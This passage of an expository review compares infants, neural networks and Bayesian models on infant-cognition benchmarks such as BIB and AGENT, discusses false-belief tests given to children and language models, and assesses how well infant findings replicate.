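The other four results don't show that infants lack these abilities, since earlier experiments with livelier displays had found evidence for most of them. Stojnić and colleagues suggest some problems with the films. In the task about individuals, the newcomer appears only in the expected ending, so infants may have looked at it because it was new. The walls also moved in several tasks, and infants may have taken the new layout for a different place. The key was unfamiliar, whereas earlier studies had used tools that infants already knew or had a chance to handle.

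In the inefficient-agent films for infants, an agent that had wandered from the start then took either a direct or an indirect path. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from this agent, because their looking did not differ significantly between this task and the efficient-agent task. This evidence is weak because the infants had no clear preference between the two endings, and failing to find a difference between tasks does not establish that infants treat them alike.

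### Three networks compared with the infants

Stojnić and colleagues tested three neural networks on the same films. All three followed the design of ToMnet, a "theory of mind" network that condenses an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers and uses it to predict what the agent will do next. Two predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the film.

The networks differed most from the infants in the preference task. One network predicted that the agent would return to the same place, while the other two networks' predictions favored neither the same object nor the same place. Gandhi and colleagues had already noticed that their networks tended to predict a move to whichever object was closer, whatever the agent had chosen before. On the efficient-agent films, however, the networks were right, and by a larger margin than the infants.

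Two of the networks' other apparent successes had simpler explanations. They did well on the films with a key only when the barrier was absent or out of the way, so predicting that agents go straight to objects would have been enough. The frame-predicting network did well on blocked goals but failed the other two tasks about preferences. It had probably learned only that agents go to objects and can't pass through walls.

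Stojnić and colleagues also calculated how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across the six tasks. The distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. An imaginary viewer with no expectations would have been closer, at 0.143. That result partly reflects how small the infants' average differences were. A network with strong and correct expectations would also be far from the infants by this measure. The preference films are better evidence that the networks lacked something infants have, because they showed a specific difference between the two groups.

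### A model with goals written in

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that nearly solved BIB by building in what the networks had failed to learn. The model assumes that each agent has preferences among objects, chooses one as its goal and plans a route to it with some degree of efficiency. It then infers the goal and efficiency that best explain the movements it observes. It is Bayesian, meaning that it assigns a probability to each possible explanation and raises or lowers it as evidence arrives. It is hierarchical because it learns about the agent's goal in each film and about the agent's lasting preferences and efficiency across films.

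The model initially assumes that both objects are equally attractive. If an agent then clearly chooses object A in all eight films, the model puts the probability that it will choose A again at (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90 per cent. The extra 1 and 2 come from the initial assumption, which keeps the probability from reaching 100 per cent after a few films.

To interpret movement, the model calculates how likely an agent with a given goal is to make each move:

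*P*(move) = exp(*βQ*(move)) / sum of exp(*βQ*) over all possible moves

Here *Q* is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that move, and *β* is the agent's efficiency. When *β* is zero, the agent moves at random. The higher *β* is, the more strongly the agent favours the lowest-cost route.

In an invented example, an agent stands between A on the left and B on the right and can only step left or right. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the journey, one out and one back. If *β* is 0.8, the highest value Tan and colleagues allow, an agent heading for B will step right 83 per cent of the time and an agent heading for A only 17 per cent. Each step to the right therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is heading for B rather than A by about five. The table shows what happens in the unexpected ending, when an agent that has always chosen A heads for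 B.

| Steps towards B | Probability that the goal is A | Probability that the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 7% | 93% |

The model measures surprise partly by how far these probabilities move from where they started. By the third step they have moved 83 percentage points. In the expected ending, where the agent goes to A, they can't move more than 10. This comparison doesn't include the path, so a familiar route to the wrong object doesn't mislead the model.

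Two other measures of surprise are how much the model has to revise its estimate of the agent's efficiency and how badly all its explanations fit the latest movement. The model turns each of the three measures into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so one strong surprise is enough to make a film implausible. It keeps a separate record for each agent, so a new agent starts with no known preference. It also removes unreachable objects from the list of possible goals, and its planner takes into account that keys open locks.

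This model scored between 96.0 and 99.7 per cent on BIB's five groups of tasks. The films therefore contain enough information to solve the tasks, so excessive ambiguity does not explain the networks' failures. The result also shows that a few assumptions about preferences, planning and individuals are enough for a high score.

The model had help, though. It reads each shape's identity and position from a data file instead of the film, although Tan and colleagues report that a version that first converted three-dimensional scenes into such data did about as well. They also built in the rules of the grid world, and they tuned the measures of surprise partly by hand and partly on 220 artificial episodes. Some of those episodes were implausible, whereas BIB's own training films never show anything implausible.

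BIB's agents have fixed preferences and mostly take short routes, as the model assumes. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) warn in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* that such models may do poorly in real situations that don't match their designers' assumptions. The model's high score also doesn't show that it matches infants on these films, because it was almost perfect on tasks where the 11-month-olds showed no clear expectation. Infants might still reason about goals much as the model does but misunderstand the key or the overhead view.

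### AGENT's four scenarios

A model with built-in planning also did better on AGENT, a set of tests from IBM, MIT and Harvard (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021). *AGENT* used three-dimensional animations with ramps, platforms, doors and bridges. The researchers checked the animations with adults, who on average rated the endings designed to be surprising as more surprising, whereas the BIB team went on to test infants.

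Two of AGENT's four scenarios, goal preferences and action efficiency, overlap with BIB. One version of the efficiency scenario includes an agent that passes straight through a wall, to detect any model that always expects the straightest path regardless of obstacles.

In the third scenario, the viewer has to infer an obstacle that it can't see. An agent jumps while partly hidden behind a screen, and then the screen falls. A wall behind the screen would explain the jump, so the surprising endings reveal no wall, a wall low enough to get over with less effort, or a wall with a doorway. The low wall and the doorway prevent a model from succeeding just by reacting to an empty space. One-year-olds made this kind of inference in a 2003 study by Gergely Csibra and colleagues.

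The fourth scenario is about how much effort a goal is worth. The agent climbs a medium wall to reach one object and gives up only when the wall is very high. For a second object, it climbs a low wall but gives up at a medium one. The agent doesn't choose between the objects until the test, so the viewer has to infer from its effort that it prefers the first. Shari Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that ten-month-olds can make this inference.

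Shu and colleagues compared an extended version of ToMnet with BIPaCK, a model that combines backward reasoning about plans with a physics simulation. The network was reasonably accurate when its training and test films were similar, but much less accurate when the obstacles were arranged differently or when it was tested on a different scenario from the one it was trained on. BIPaCK performed better under both changes because it already had representations of planning, objects and physics. Like Tan's model, it started with an advantage that the network lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that a network could never learn to do the same.

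Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, wanted to test their network on AGENT but could not obtain code for the benchmark or its models. They tried and failed to rebuild the method from the AGENT paper, and knew of no other group that had published results on the benchmark.

### Networks that learned more from the films

Later networks did better on BIB without built-in goals. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier frames matter for predicting the next one. To keep the computation manageable, it processed only the three patches that changed most in each frame. Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE, which receives each scene as a list of shapes and their spatial relations. Li and colleagues trained another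 transformer on pixels alone.

The table gives the percentage of pairs each one got right, along with scores for the original frame-predicting network and Tan's Bayesian model. The Bayesian model and IRENE take scene data as input, while the other three take the films themselves.

| Films | Original network, 2021 | Video transformer, 2023 | IRENE, 2024 | Li's transformer, 2024 | Bayesian model, 2022 |
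|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 73.7 | 99.7 |
| Preference of an individual | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 99.2 |
| Blocked goal | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 99.7 |
| Familiar path now inefficient | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
| Efficient and inefficient agents | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 96.6 |
| Tool, no barrier | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Tool, barrier out of the way | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 57.3 | 97.0 |
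| Tool, barrier in the way | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 21.4 | 99.7 |

The first row matters most for the argument about built-in knowledge. Like the infants, two networks trained only to predict films predicted that agents would return to the same object in a new place. So a machine can pass this task without having goals written in, although the networks passed it less reliably than the Bayesian model. They may also pass it in a simpler way. The video transformer did almost as well after one familiarisation film as after eight, so it apparently wasn't accumulating evidence about the agent's preference. In about half the cases, the part of the film that most affected its prediction came from the last two frames, which show where the agent ended up.

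The shortcuts were clearer in the tool films. In the frames that Hein and Diepold's network predicted, the key usually vanished on the first step, before the agent had reached it, and the barrier often disappeared near the end even if nobody had used the key. In the training films the key is always next to the agent and the barrier is always gone by the end, so the network had learned the timing of the disappearances but not their cause. Li's transformer made a similar mistake and scored only 21.4 per cent when the barrier was in the way.

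Bortoletto and colleagues found that leaving all the films with keys out of training raised IRENE's average on the tool task from 71.5 to 80.4 per cent. A network that has never seen a key has no basis for predicting that an agent will fetch one, and in two of the three kinds of tool film the agent shouldn't fetch it. The average for this task is therefore a poor measure of whether a network understands tools, and only the films with the barrier in the way test this properly.

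IRENE was the first of these networks to do well on the preferences of individuals, and Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can attach preferences to particular agents. This is doubtful, because IRENE was at chance on whether an agent has a preferred object at all. A simplified version that received only the relations between neighbouring shapes scored 98.2 per cent on individuals but 49.8 per cent on preferred objects. These networks may have been responding to the newcomer, which appears in only one of the two endings, a flaw that may also have distracted the infants. Alternatively, preferences may be easier to detect in the films about individuals, because the objects there keep changing places.

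Li and colleagues also added eight tasks with more complicated social scenes. In two of them, one agent removes a barrier for a second agent or puts one in its way. The viewer should expect the second agent to approach a helper and avoid a hinderer. Their transformer got 60.7 per cent of the helping pairs right and 58.3 per cent of the hindering pairs. In the tasks about beliefs, it predicted that an agent would find a moved object whether or not the agent had seen the move.

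Li's comparison includes no multimodal language models. Its networks were trained specifically for the benchmark, on the benchmark's own films, and some are tiny. The video transformer has about 770,000 parameters, compared with 115 million for the small version of V-JEPA. Their mistakes, like the PIAGET results, can't support the diagnostic claim. The most useful films to give a multimodal model would be the preference films, where going to the familiar place is the wrong answer, and the films with the barrier in the way, where going straight to the object is wrong.

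## False-belief tasks for children and for language models

The films in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark mostly test whether a viewer can work out what an agent wants. Predicting what people will do often also requires knowing what they believe. Psychologists use the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, to test whether children understand that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. The task is the best-known test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others.

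In the version of the false-belief task that Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues used in 1985, an experimenter acts out a story with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work, because otherwise a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two further questions, about where the marble is now and where it was at the start. These check that a child who gives the right answer has followed the story.

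Children under about four tend to choose the box, where the marble really is. Typical four-year-olds often pass, according to the summary of classic studies by Dhole (2026), in *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, although Mao and colleagues add that the ability isn't fully stable until five or six. (Some looking-time studies suggest that infants already expect people to act on false beliefs, but psychologists dispute how reliable those studies are.)

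In a second version, the child sees that a crayon box contains sweets and has to say what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains.

### Kosinski's written stories

In February 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that language models could pass written versions of both tasks. The 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of them, and the January 2022 version solved about 70 per cent. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved about 90 per cent, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. Nobody had trained the models to do this, so he suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

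A model could get such scores by always assuming that the character is wrong. Kosinski therefore redesigned the test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). Each of its 40 tasks has a false-belief story and three control stories in which the character should have a true belief, for example because someone has phoned to say that the object has moved. Each task also repeats all four stories with the two places or the two contents swapped. The model answers one question about the facts and one about the character's belief for each of the eight stories, and solves the task only if all 16 answers are right.

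Rewriting the stories reduced GPT-3.5's score from 90 to 60 per cent, and adding the controls reduced it further, to 20 per cent. The two changes together reduced GPT-4's score only from 95 to 75 per cent. GPT-4 solved 90 per cent of the tasks about mislabelled containers but only 60 per cent of those about moved objects.

The strict scoring exaggerates the difference between the two models. If a model got each answer right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right on about 19 per cent of the tasks (0.9 to the power of 16). At 98 per cent, it would do so on about 72 per cent. Strict scoring also makes the comparison with children less exact. Kosinski matched GPT-4's score of 75 per cent to the average for six-year-olds across 178 studies, but noted that studies of people usually score less strictly.

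### Ullman's altered stories

The psychologist Tomer Ullman responded to Kosinski's first version within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he took two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and made small changes that should reverse the answer.

In one of the original stories, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label. When GPT-3.5 continued the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99 per cent. Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95 per cent.

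GPT-3.5 did better when Ullman asked the question indirectly. It had to say what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating, and it gave "popcorn" a probability of 58 per cent, against 36 per cent for the alternative. An earlier draft reported the opposite result, apparently because the prompt contained an extra space. The model probably does not track Sam's belief reliably if an extra space can change its answer.

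In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. The table shows how confidently GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer about what the character believes in each altered story.

| Alteration | Right answer | Probability of GPT-3.5's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Anything but chocolate | 98% |
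| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | Box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 99% |

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplications correctly but can't multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised the simple ones. A score of 99 per cent would hide this.

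Kosinski replied that Ullman had chosen only two of the 40 tasks, and that failures on a few stories don't show how many a model can solve. He added that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. His first objection is weak, because Ullman wanted to know how GPT-3.5 reached its answers, not how often they were right. The second is stronger, but it doesn't explain the mistake about Mark, because that story requires no knowledge of materials.

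### Adults also fail altered stories

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) checked Ullman's assumption that people would find the altered stories easy. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, adults and the 2023 models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B all scored close to the maximum. The researchers then gave altered stories in Ullman's style to the models and to 757 people, each of whom read one. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of the alterations.

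This means that a model's failure on an altered story is not enough to show that it lacks an ability people have, although people still did significantly better than the models. Ullman came to a similar view in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which warns that altered stories add other demands, such as reasoning about materials or following a longer plot.

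Hu and colleagues also explain how a story can change when a tester writes it down. A child watching dolls sees everything at once and picks out what matters, but a reader assumes the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. If a story about a transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside, a reader may conclude she has to rely on the label. In another published test item, a label "confusingly" reads "video files". The word "confusingly" hints that someone will be confused, although the character's boss then tells her what is really on the drive.

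Strachan and colleagues also show that a single score can mislead. They tested whether models understand a faux pas, such as a guest calling a friend's new curtains horrible. They asked whether the guest knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer to such questions was always no. LLaMA2-70B beat the human participants, whereas GPT-4 did badly because it avoided committing to an answer, usually replying that there wasn't enough information. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. They then wrote new stories, in some of which the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 changed its answers accordingly, but LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish these from stories that gave no hint either way, so its high score on the original test came largely from a bias towards answering "didn't know".

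### Newer models on new alterations

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore used new stories, written for seven types of alteration. It tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and Claude with this reasoning switched off. The table gives each model's average score. A right answer with a sound explanation earned full marks, and a nearly right answer earned half.

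| Model | Five other alterations | Moved object, transparent containers | Moved object, "on" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude without reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The models passed most of the altered tasks that GPT-3.5 had failed, and reasoning helped Claude. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find the right answer more reliably, but doubt that it gives them a new kind of theory of mind.

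The two remaining failures are harder to interpret. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It apparently matched the story to the familiar plot without accounting for the flower being in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But the question is slightly ambiguous, since Adu might well head for the chest before noticing the suitcase. The study has no human scores for these stories, so it is unclear how many people would give Claude's answer.

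Scores can fall much further when researchers search for stories that models get wrong. ExploreToM, a program that Melanie Sclar and colleagues published in 2025, generates stories in which characters come and go, talk, and move things. On the hardest stories it found, GPT-4o scored 9 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0 per cent. The program selected for failure, much as adversarial filtering did for the text benchmarks, so these scores don't measure how the models do on typical stories.

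All of these models now have successors, which may do better on the same alterations.

### Stories with pictures and tasks that require action

Written false-belief stories may be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and Dhole calls most such tasks trivial for them. But children usually see the story as well as hear it. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) note that most theory of mind tests of language models use only text. Their *LEVANTE-bench* is one of the few to include illustrated stories with questions that children have also answered. Evidence from animations is also limited, because Li and colleagues used their films about beliefs to test only networks trained for the benchmark, not multimodal models.

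*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models that can state what someone believes don't always behave accordingly. In 2023, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track the beliefs of characters in a story but struggled to choose an action that took those beliefs into account. In Decrypto, a communication game in which players must consider what teammates and opponents know, language models did worse than both people and simple programs that compare word meanings.

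*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief. The differences between scores on its false-belief tasks imply success rates of about 80 per cent for GPT-5, 55 per cent for people, 48 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 34 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two older, smaller Claude models almost never succeeded. So at least one model was better than people at this kind of planning, while others that easily answer ordinary false-belief questions did worse.

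### What a pass in text shows

One explanation for why models pass these tasks is that they have learned how false-belief stories usually end from the many examples in their training data. There is direct evidence that they have also learned findings from the research. In an experiment from the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was given a story in which a girl leaves her violin in one of four containers and her sister moves it. It had to predict what probability the average person would give to the girl looking in the original container. GPT-5 predicted 80 to 85 per cent, but people's answers averaged between 59 and 71. In roughly half of its written reasoning, it mentioned research findings, such as that 80 to 90 per cent of people choose the original container. Those studies typically used two containers, so GPT-5 had applied their results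 to a different task.

Hu and colleagues add that a company can keep training its model on published failures. The model then passes each altered story once it is known, without getting better at reasoning about beliefs. They compare this to a program that looks up multiplication answers in a table and adds the correct answer to the table after each mistake, which raises its score without teaching it how to multiply.

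Kosinski replies that exposure to stories doesn't count against a model, because children also seem to learn about beliefs from stories and conversation. He argues that a model needs something like theory of mind to adapt what it has read to the controls and reversed stories. De Haan and colleagues go further and treat behaving as if one has the skill as equivalent to having it, as Turing did for thinking. On this view, a model that answers correctly however the story changes has the skill.

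Ullman disagrees, and thinks the task can be a good test for children but a poor one for machines, because children encounter far less language and we have reason to think their minds work differently. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend following animal research by ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time and combining several kinds of evidence.

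Both sides predict that a model will pass a familiar story, so a pass can't settle the matter. The most useful behavioural evidence comes from giving new stories in which the usual ending is wrong to a model that nobody can update afterwards, and to people for comparison. If the model depends on remembered plots, it should keep giving the usual ending. The 2026 results on altered stories are mixed by this standard, with correct answers on most alterations but the usual ending on two.

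Researchers can also look for the difference inside a model. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, on three kinds of problem about outdated records, only the first of which involves a mind. In the first, a character misses a change and so has an outdated belief. In the second, a photograph taken before the change is out of date. In the third, a Python program copies a list and then alters the original, so the copy keeps the old value.

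Sahin and colleagues studied attention heads, small components that pass information between words. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a matched problem and measured how far the answer shifted. In Qwen, one group of heads signalled whether the record was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. Mostly the same heads mattered for belief stories, photograph problems and Python problems. The researchers then added the "out of date" signal from the photograph problems to belief stories. It changed the answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did, and the signal from Python had about three-quarters of that effect.

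If the model only recalled Sally-Anne stories, we wouldn't expect it to use the same parts for Python, so this overlap is good evidence against the simplest memory explanation. But it also doesn't support the claim that the model has a special faculty for understanding minds. In people, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no parts of the model specific to beliefs, though they did not rule them out. They used only three story templates, so the model might still be following a very abstract pattern, and they haven't tested whether the same heads handle the more varied plots of ExploreToM.

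Experiments that vary the training text could test its role more directly. Hu and colleagues suggest training otherwise identical models with and without words such as "know" and "believe", and researchers could do the same with false-belief stories. If a model trained without any such stories still passed false-belief tests, memorised stories could not explain its success. Dhole's tests of two small models trained on child-directed speech are a first step towards studying models with limited training text. Both models answered seven of eleven Sally-Anne questions correctly, but eleven questions are too few to show much.

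## How reliable the infant findings are

Developmental benchmarks base their correct answers on research on children. Testers mark a model wrong if it fails to expect what infants expect, so an item based on a false finding measures nothing useful. The spoken false-belief task has a reliable basis, since Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) describe findings from such tasks as highly replicable. Findings from younger children vary much more in how well they replicate, and one of the most famous did not replicate in the largest study to test it.

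### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a character who tried and failed to climb a steep hill. Sometimes a helper bumped the climber up the hill, and sometimes a hinderer bumped it down. After the infants had watched both events until they lost interest, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer and noted which one they reached for. Fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds and all twelve 6-month-olds chose the helper. Infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. According to *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Hamlin and colleagues concluded that the ability to evaluate individuals by how they treat others is innate.

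DARPA's plans relied heavily on this work. Gunning cited Hamlin for three of his eleven milestones about agents: inferring whether agents help or hinder, learning which agents to reach for, and understanding what agents can see. His references were imprecise. For the first two he gave Hamlin's university web page, and for the third a paper whose title is about infants preferring those who harm dissimilar others.

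The later list by Moore and colleagues has two separate concepts about helping. The first is an expectation that other agents will seek out those who behave helpfully. The second is the viewer's own preference for helpful agents. Hamlin's reaching test measures only the second.

In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill, so critics suggested that infants may simply have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, used new shows to test this explanation against a social one, in which infants respond to whether the climber looks towards the top as if trying to get there. She concluded that the climber's gaze drove the infants' choices.

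Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to repeat a related experiment, in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. The first attempt copied the published method as closely as possible. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper. If three-quarters of infants preferred helpers, a result that low would occur about twice in a thousand experiments.

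The largest replication came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment and pool their data. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Overall, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, close to the 50 per cent expected if infants had no preference. With several hundred infants, chance would move that figure by only about four to six points either way, so the finding is very hard to reconcile with the original result. The main weakness is that the analysis leaves out 451 of the infants tested, but they would have had to be very different from the rest to restore an effect of the original size.

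*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference for helpers, using a story about a ball and measuring where infants looked instead of which character they reached for. It suggests that the ball story may produce a larger effect than the hill story, and that looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they need a replication as large as the ManyBabies one. Until then, testers shouldn't mark a machine wrong for failing to prefer the helper in the hill story.

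### False belief before the age of four

The record for false belief in toddlers is similar. Children under about four usually fail the spoken task, but in 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds passed a version that didn't require an answer. They measured anticipatory looking, using an eye tracker to record where each child looked just before an actor moved. The toddlers looked towards where she would go if she still held her outdated belief. Many similar reports followed, and they led some psychologists to the view that theory of mind is present from infancy (Kaltefleiter, 2022). On this view, toddlers understand false beliefs but fail the spoken task because it demands more of them than watching a scene does (Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2017).

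Several groups then failed to repeat these findings. Doerrenberg and colleagues tested 66 two-year-olds on four measures and could not replicate the results for anticipatory looking or for a task in which the child communicates with an adult. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* describes two preregistered studies that used more realistic scenes, in case the older films were too artificial. The results still fit simpler explanations than an understanding of others' beliefs.

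*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) found a more basic problem: the films did not reliably get two-year-olds to predict what the actor would do. If a child makes no prediction, the test can't show what the child thinks the actor believes. The paper therefore concludes that this experiment can no longer count as evidence that infants have theory of mind, but takes no position on whether they do.

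In a second ManyBabies project, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* tested something easier, only whether viewers distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who doesn't. Pilot studies had confirmed that toddlers anticipated an agent's action in these films when only its goal mattered. In the main study, the 703 adults distinguished knowledge from ignorance, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not do so in the predicted way.

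Powell and colleagues had warned that a child could pass some infant false-belief tasks by tracking only whether somebody is ignorant, without representing a false belief. The toddlers in the ManyBabies study did not clearly show even that simpler ability. They might lack it, or they might have it but not use it quickly enough to guide where they look.

Rubio-Fernández (2019), in *Publication standards in infancy research*, reviewed fifteen false-belief studies that use violation of expectation and found no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results became significant. But she found possible inaccuracies in how they measured attention, and no agreement on basic experimental settings.

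### What a longer look means

Even when an infant result can be repeated, psychologists disagree about what it shows. On the rich reading, an infant who looks longer at an impossible event has reasoned about the objects or agents in it. On the lean reading, the infant looks longer because of something in the picture, such as a new movement or a familiar one not yet fully taken in. Dunn and Bremner (2016) name Marshall Haith, Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks among those who explain looking times by perceptual preferences.

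The drawbridge experiment is hard to interpret because infants looked longer at an impossible swing that was already familiar to them. On the rich reading, that familiarity makes the result stronger. But some infants may not have been fully bored with the swing, and the lean reading is that they looked longer because they still preferred it.

A factorial design, like that of the PIAGET films, can separate novelty from plausibility. *Infant cognition* (2009) proposed such designs for infant research and used pupil dilation as a further measure. The table shows a factorial design for the drawbridge experiment.

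| | Infant already used to the movement | Movement is new to the infant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Full swing, box out of the way | Short swing, stopped by the box |
| Impossible | Full swing, through the box | Full swing through the box, after getting used to the short swing |

Looking times should differ between the columns if only novelty or familiarity matters, and between the rows if only impossibility matters. The 1985 experiment compared the bottom left cell with the top right, and its control group covered the top left. It did not include the bottom right cell, where the impossible movement is also the new one.

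Researchers who favour the rich reading usually add control conditions, such as the one with the box off to the side, or a second measure of surprise. Dunn and Bremner tested whether social looking (looking towards another person) could distinguish a reaction to novelty alone from a reaction to a secretly swapped object.

Others doubt that better controls will be enough. *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022) argued that psychologists should stop using the method because it depends on too many questionable assumptions and its findings are inconclusive. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended the method, noting that researchers have used it in thousands of studies.

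The best quantitative evidence comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024). They combined 76 experiments on objects and agents, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, and measured two effects in each experiment. The novelty effect is how much longer infants looked at a new but expected event than at the last repetition of the old one. The expectation effect is how much longer they looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one.

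Infants looked about 1.7 seconds longer at something visually new and a further 2.1 seconds longer at something unexpected. They looked longer at the unexpected event in 62 of the 76 experiments. There was some sign that journals had favoured positive results, but the expectation effect remained above zero after two kinds of correction for this bias.

Kunin and colleagues then tested the lean reading, that infants look longer at unexpected events only because those events look new. If that were right, whatever strengthens the novelty effect should also strengthen the expectation effect, but the results didn't fit this prediction. Infants who lost interest in the old event faster reacted more strongly to visual novelty, but no more strongly to unexpected events. Younger infants had a larger expectation effect than older ones, while the novelty effect did not clearly change with age. The expectation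 effect was also about the same whether or not the expected event looked newer than the unexpected one.

This is strong evidence against the simplest lean reading, in which novelty explains everything. It doesn't fully establish the rich reading, because an infant could notice that an event breaks a familiar pattern without reasoning about why. The evidence is also limited because Shari Liu, one of the researchers, is first author of 21 of the 107 experiments they collected, including controls. The dataset has no papers from before 2005, so it excludes the drawbridge experiment.

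The average effect, 0.29 standard deviations, is also too small to detect reliably with 25 infants, the average number in an experiment. If an infant's looking times for the two events correlate at about 0.5, researchers would need roughly 95 infants to detect an effect of that size four times in five. With the two corrected estimates, they would need between 150 and 290. A single small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that infants lack an ability. The same is true of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark tasks on which infants showed no clear expectation.

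### The gap between looking and reaching

The findings from the lean side that are hardest to reconcile with the rich reading come from older children. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a 1992 experiment by Spelke and colleagues in which infants aged two and a half months watched a ball roll behind a screen towards a wall. The screen then rose to show the ball resting either against the near side of the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through. The infants looked longer when the ball was on the far side, which suggests that they expected the wall to stop it.

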